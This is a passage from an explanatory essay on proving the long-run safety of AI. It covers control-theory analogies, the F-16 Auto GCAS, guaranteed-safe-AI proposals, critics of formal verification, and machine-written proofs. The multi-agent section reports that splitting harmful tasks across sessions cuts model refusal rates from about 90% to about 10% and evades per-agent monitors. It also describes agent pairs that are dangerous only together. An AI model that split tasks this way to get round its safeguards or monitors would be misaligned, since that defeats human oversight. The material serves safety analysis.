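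*Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) goes further and simulates robots that don't rely on others to cooperate. They share the space with adversarial robots and uncooperative ones, including one that holds a constant course. Each robot still has to predict how the others will move, for example by assuming they will travel in straight lines.

### Competing AI developers

A robot can usually ignore others that are far away. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) uses this to divide the problem, so each robot only has to avoid colliding with its neighbours. AI developers have no equivalent of distance, because they all add to the same gap. A country can't protect itself from a dangerous system abroad just by regulating its own companies.

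The robots' limits are also much easier to establish than a company's. A robot's motors limit how fast it can accelerate, and its neighbours can watch it move. An AI company may discover a better training method and hide it, so its rivals may not learn how fast it can advance until it already has. A common limit of the kind OpenAI proposed in 2026 would be a guarantee in the assume-guarantee sense, but rivals can rely on it only if they can check that it is being followed.

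The set of developers can also change. Suppose all five original developers brake fully, but new ones of the same size enter and accelerate. At r = 2, the highest safe gap falls from 6 to 5 with one entrant, 3.3 with two and 0 with three. A proof for five developers doesn't cover a sixth, even if the original five keep their commitments. An agreement therefore has to restrict entry, require entrants to join or keep enough braking power in reserve.

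### Large populations of AI agents

AI agents create some of the same problems inside a single company. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct agents that are harmless alone but dangerous in certain pairs. One agent only sends a number. Another runs a dangerous program if the number it receives matches its own secret number, and otherwise stops.

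Therefore, no list of approved agents can allow every safe combination and exclude every unsafe one. Suppose sender 1 sends the number 1 and sender 2 sends the number 2, while receiver 1 responds to 1 and receiver 2 responds to 2. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But the list would then approve sender 1 with receiver 1, which is unsafe. A stricter list could still guarantee safety, for example by allowing only senders, but it would exclude many harmless combinations.

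Agents can also divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Franco and Gershenson describe experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused 88–96% of harmful tasks when given them whole. When the researchers split the tasks across separate sessions, refusal rates fell to 6–17%. If each agent has its own monitor, every monitor may classify its part correctly and still miss the harmful task. A monitor with access to all the agents' records would have a better chance of detecting it, but the agents may belong to different companies.

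Spera (2026) points out in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that if a forbidden action requires two capabilities, two agents that each have only one of them are safe separately but not together. Of 900 recorded tasks that used several software tools, 42.6% had a step that required two or more capabilities at once. Most such steps are presumably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often combinations are dangerous, but it suggests that testing one capability at a time misses a common way agents work.

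These results are consistent with assume-guarantee reasoning. The agents passed tests in which nobody supplied the missing number, program or capability. A valid proof for the group would have to assume that nobody will supply it, and the check of the connections between agents would fail if another agent could supply it.

That check becomes harder as the population grows, because the number of possible joint states rises exponentially with the number of agents. The survey *Some Recent Aspects of Differential Game Theory* covers *mean-field games*, which address this problem by tracking how a very large population is distributed across states instead of following each player. These models suit many small actors better than a few companies that can each change the outcome.

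Average failure rates also don't show whether agents are likely to fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of malfunctioning, and society can cope with up to 50 failures at once. If the agents fail independently, ten fail on average and more than 50 almost never do. If they all share a flaw that has a 1% chance of appearing, each agent's failure rate is still 1%, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together.

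Agents that were independent at first may also copy one another's mistakes. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that when language models deliberate in sequence, early judgements can spread whether or not they are correct, and changing the order of the models can change the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing groups of agents even when each agent has passed its own evaluation, and testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Running such tests on agents from rival companies would require the companies to share access before anything had gone wrong.

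## Judging a claim of guaranteed long-run safety

A company that offers a proof of its AI's long-run safety is making several claims, and a correct proof establishes only some of them. A reviewer can check the claims by asking eight questions in order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later answers useless. For example, if the state leaves out something important, any probability calculated from it describes the wrong system.

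1. What is the state? Reviewers should look for two situations that the model treats as identical but that would develop differently, such as two labs with equal products, one of which is holding back a large improvement.
2. Who fixed the acceptable set? Developers who choose their own limits may choose ones they are sure to meet. Reviewers should also look for a disaster that satisfies every limit.
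3. What supports the model? The best evidence is a record of predictions that could have failed, especially predictions about what the controls do.
4. Who holds the controls? Reviewers need to know how quickly these people can act and why they would.
5. Which disturbances does the claim cover? There should be a stated range, and one rule for the controls that works against everything in it.
6. For how long, and with what probability? A yearly figure isn't enough, because small risks accumulate.
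7. Is the present state inside the certified set, even after allowing for errors and delays in measuring it?
8. What happens if an assumption fails? Somebody should be watching for this, with a fallback ready and enough time to use it.

Reviewers also need to test the assumptions together. Suppose a society in the gap model reports a gap of 4 and growth of 1.5. Under full braking the gap would peak at 6.25, below the limit of 10. But the report might be a year old, orders to brake might take a year to work, and the brakes might have half their expected strength. The first two errors each add 1.5 to the peak, and the third adds 2.25. Any two leave the peak at or below 10, but all three raise it to 11.5. A reviewer who tested them only one at a time or in pairs would approve the claim.

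### A system that passes: the F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn or lost track of where they are. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 crashes between 1992 and 2004, in which 24 people died.

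Since 2014, many F-16s have carried a safety filter called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that it combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. An earlier system only gave warnings, some of them false, according to the military news site SOFREP. An unconscious pilot could not respond to those warnings.

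The basic calculation is like the one in the gap model. Suppose a jet is descending at 200 metres per second, and pulling up slows the descent by 40 metres per second each second. The jet loses 200²/(2 × 40) = 500 metres of height while pulling up. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 200 metres, so the system has to act while the jet is at least 700 metres above the ground.

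The eight questions have good answers here, mainly because the claim is narrow. The state consists of a few quantities that instruments measure continuously, and nobody disputes that hitting the ground is unacceptable. The model combines flight mechanics with a map, and engineers could test it on real aircraft. Air Combat Command reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. If real emergencies resemble the tests, these results rule out, at the usual 5% level, a failure rate above about 0.18% per pull-up.

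The flight computer keeps checking whether a pull-up would still work. It can move the controls itself, although the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes. The safety claim covers flying a working aircraft into mapped ground, but not engine failure or enemy fire. Officials hoped to reduce the risk by 98%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and did not promise to eliminate it. Each rescue ends with the aircraft climbing away, so nobody has to predict what will happen over the next century. If an assumption is wrong, the air force may lose one aircraft, but it can correct the system in the others.

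The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving ten aircraft and eleven pilots, most recently in July 2020. That is between one and two aircraft a year, which is plausible given the two or three crashes a year before its introduction. Unlike the aircraft system, a society's fallback can't be tested 1,670 times.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should demonstrate with quantitative guarantees that those systems are safe. It considers testing inadequate on its own, noting that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. It also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had better theory.

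Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI affects the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In control terms, the world model contains the state, dynamics and disturbances; the specification defines the acceptable set; and the verifier supplies the certificate. They rank the options for each part by how much safety each option would provide if it worked.

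| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Causal models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated searches for failures | A proof short enough for people to check |

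Developers can combine models with different levels of rigour, such as a rigorous model of a sensor and a weaker one of its users. A model of human behaviour can list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier then has to check them all, as with the disturbances in a guaranteed survivable set. But Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody will be able to model social phenomena as rigorously as a sensor, so a guarantee about a whole society would rest on the weaker kind of model.

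They also give a formula for how doubts about the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe in the model should be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The formula (1 − ε)^n, where n is the number of steps, is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the guaranteed probability is 1 − nε. For 100 steps with ε = 1%, the first formula gives 37% and the second gives zero. Even with the first formula, a 99% guarantee for a century requires the yearly chance of a modelling error to stay below about 0.01%.

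Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, monitoring whether the world model still fits, and keeping a backup system ready. These are good answers to the questions about duration and failed assumptions. Who controls the AI is a harder question, because a verifier doesn't protect people from an AI whose developer doesn't use one. The paper focuses on the technical problem but acknowledges that a solution is not enough unless it is adopted globally.

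Some people object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong.

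### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which verify what it does.

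In November 2025 the programme dropped its machine-learning strand, which was meant to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Applications for the next phase were about to close, but Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into tools for building models and proofs.

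The programme's new thesis of May 2026 made a larger change. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and turns instead to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An American military programme called HACMS provides a precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. One early idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. The new tools should still support barrier functions, among other certificates, and Ammann hopes to extend the work to physical systems such as medical devices.

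In the gap model, protecting a power grid from AI-driven attacks is more like raising the limit than strengthening the brakes. If this protection raises the limit to 12, the highest safe gap at r = 2 rises from 6 to 8. A country can do this without any agreement among AI developers, which is probably its main advantage over gatekeepers. But the gap keeps growing, and at r = 2 a society that never brakes gains only one more year.

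### What critics of formal verification dispute

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

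The AI threats that people fear most are also hard to model. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Nobody could supply the starting data either, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

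One commenter replies that Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That might require little more than comparing each order with a list of forbidden sequences. But Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set bound. Dickson's objection is strong against this second goal but weak against the first. Dickson also writes as if advocates would accept only a failure rate of zero, although Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow bounds above zero.

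Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, responds in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. His main concern is to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. Another commenter agrees that engineers can feasibly prove that a program resists attack, but not that they can feasibly prove it is harmless to everything else. The program might send a series of innocent-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. A proof that rules this out would have to cover every way the program could affect the rest of the world.

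This distinction seems more important than the argument about physics. Guaranteeing that an AI system will never help push society out of its survivable set requires a model of society, while guaranteeing that a firewall will keep working requires a model of the firewall and its possible inputs.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the actual machine, which might have a hidden flaw or back door. Ammann treats this as an open problem, especially when one organization has to rely on another's proof.

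The two sides also draw different conclusions for policy. The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans selling drugs without them. Drug companies get their figures from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

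### Is safe AI mathematically impossible?

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, goes much further than Dickson and claims to prove that nobody can guarantee the safety of highly capable AI. One theorem states that the safe settings of a neural network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) have zero volume among all possible settings, so training would almost never find one.

A network with a single neuron is a counterexample. Let its output be wx + b, or zero if that is negative, for inputs x between 0 and 1, and suppose that any output above 1 is catastrophic. If the parameters w and b are both between 0 and 0.4, the output is at most 0.8, which leaves room for small errors in the input. These safe settings fill a square with an area of 0.16. Yao's proof sketch relies on small changes that turn a safe network into an unsafe one, but such changes exist only at the edge of the safe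 region, which, unlike the interior, has zero volume.

Yao's own experiment also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the 1% safety threshold. If safe policies had zero volume, the expected number would be zero.

Yao's theorem about verification is more plausible. Checking whether an arbitrary policy is safe for every input is coNP-complete. A single bad input proves a policy unsafe, but no known method can always confirm in a reasonable time that no bad input exists. This is a problem for a regulator who has to judge every possible system. A regulator could instead require developers to supply a certificate and reject any system without one, though this would also reject some safe systems. Yao leaves room for this, since the paper's options include limiting AI to forms that people can verify and developing systems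 that are safe by construction.

Safety also doesn't always require verifying the policy. Auto GCAS works without any proof about the pilot's decisions, because it checks where the aircraft is going and can take over. Such a filter still needs a good model of what it protects, but Yao's results on verifying arbitrary policies don't rule it out.

Yao is right that a tiny error rate can still be too high. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails catastrophically once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. A reviewer should therefore ask how many decisions a guarantee has to cover.

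### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, a practical objection to guaranteed safe AI was that proofs about software took too much expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

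Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that nobody has to read all those lines, because a small, trusted program checks them. The proofs also apply to compiled code, the form that runs on a computer. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026) presented a proof in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that covers a complete program for x86 processors. The x86 instructions are harder to model than those of the simpler RISC-V design that Anthropic used, but x86 processors are much more common.

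The guarantees are precise but limited. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 specific ways of calling the libraries, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. These programs exit normally, without crashing or making a memory error, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A program could meet this specification and still calculate the wrong answer. The processor could also behave differently from its model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

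Making proofs easier to produce therefore answers the objection that they take too much effort, but not Dickson's main objection. Dickson already expected AI to help with proving theorems, but much less with modelling the world. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, similarly find in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the technology but warns that verified systems can still have bugs. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier, so people will have to audit those especially carefully.

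Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* illustrates why this auditing matters. When the company verified the mathematics behind one of its projects, a mistake in the definitions that people had to take on trust made a theorem weaker than intended. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, but the team found most of the problems in Claude's work only after building a tool to review it.

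Suppose a reviewer estimates a 10% chance of an error in a proof, 10% in the specification and 20% in the world model, and treats these as independent. The chance that all three are right is about 65%. A perfect proof would raise it only to 72%. For a guarantee about society, the world model is probably much less reliable than this example assumes, so a perfect proof would help even less.

Proofs that are easy to produce could still help indirectly with the other parts. A reviewer could ask for the same proof under a thousand different models to see which assumptions the result depends on. Someone would then have to check whether those assumptions are true. A developer could also renew a proof with every software update, which would make time-limited approval more practical.
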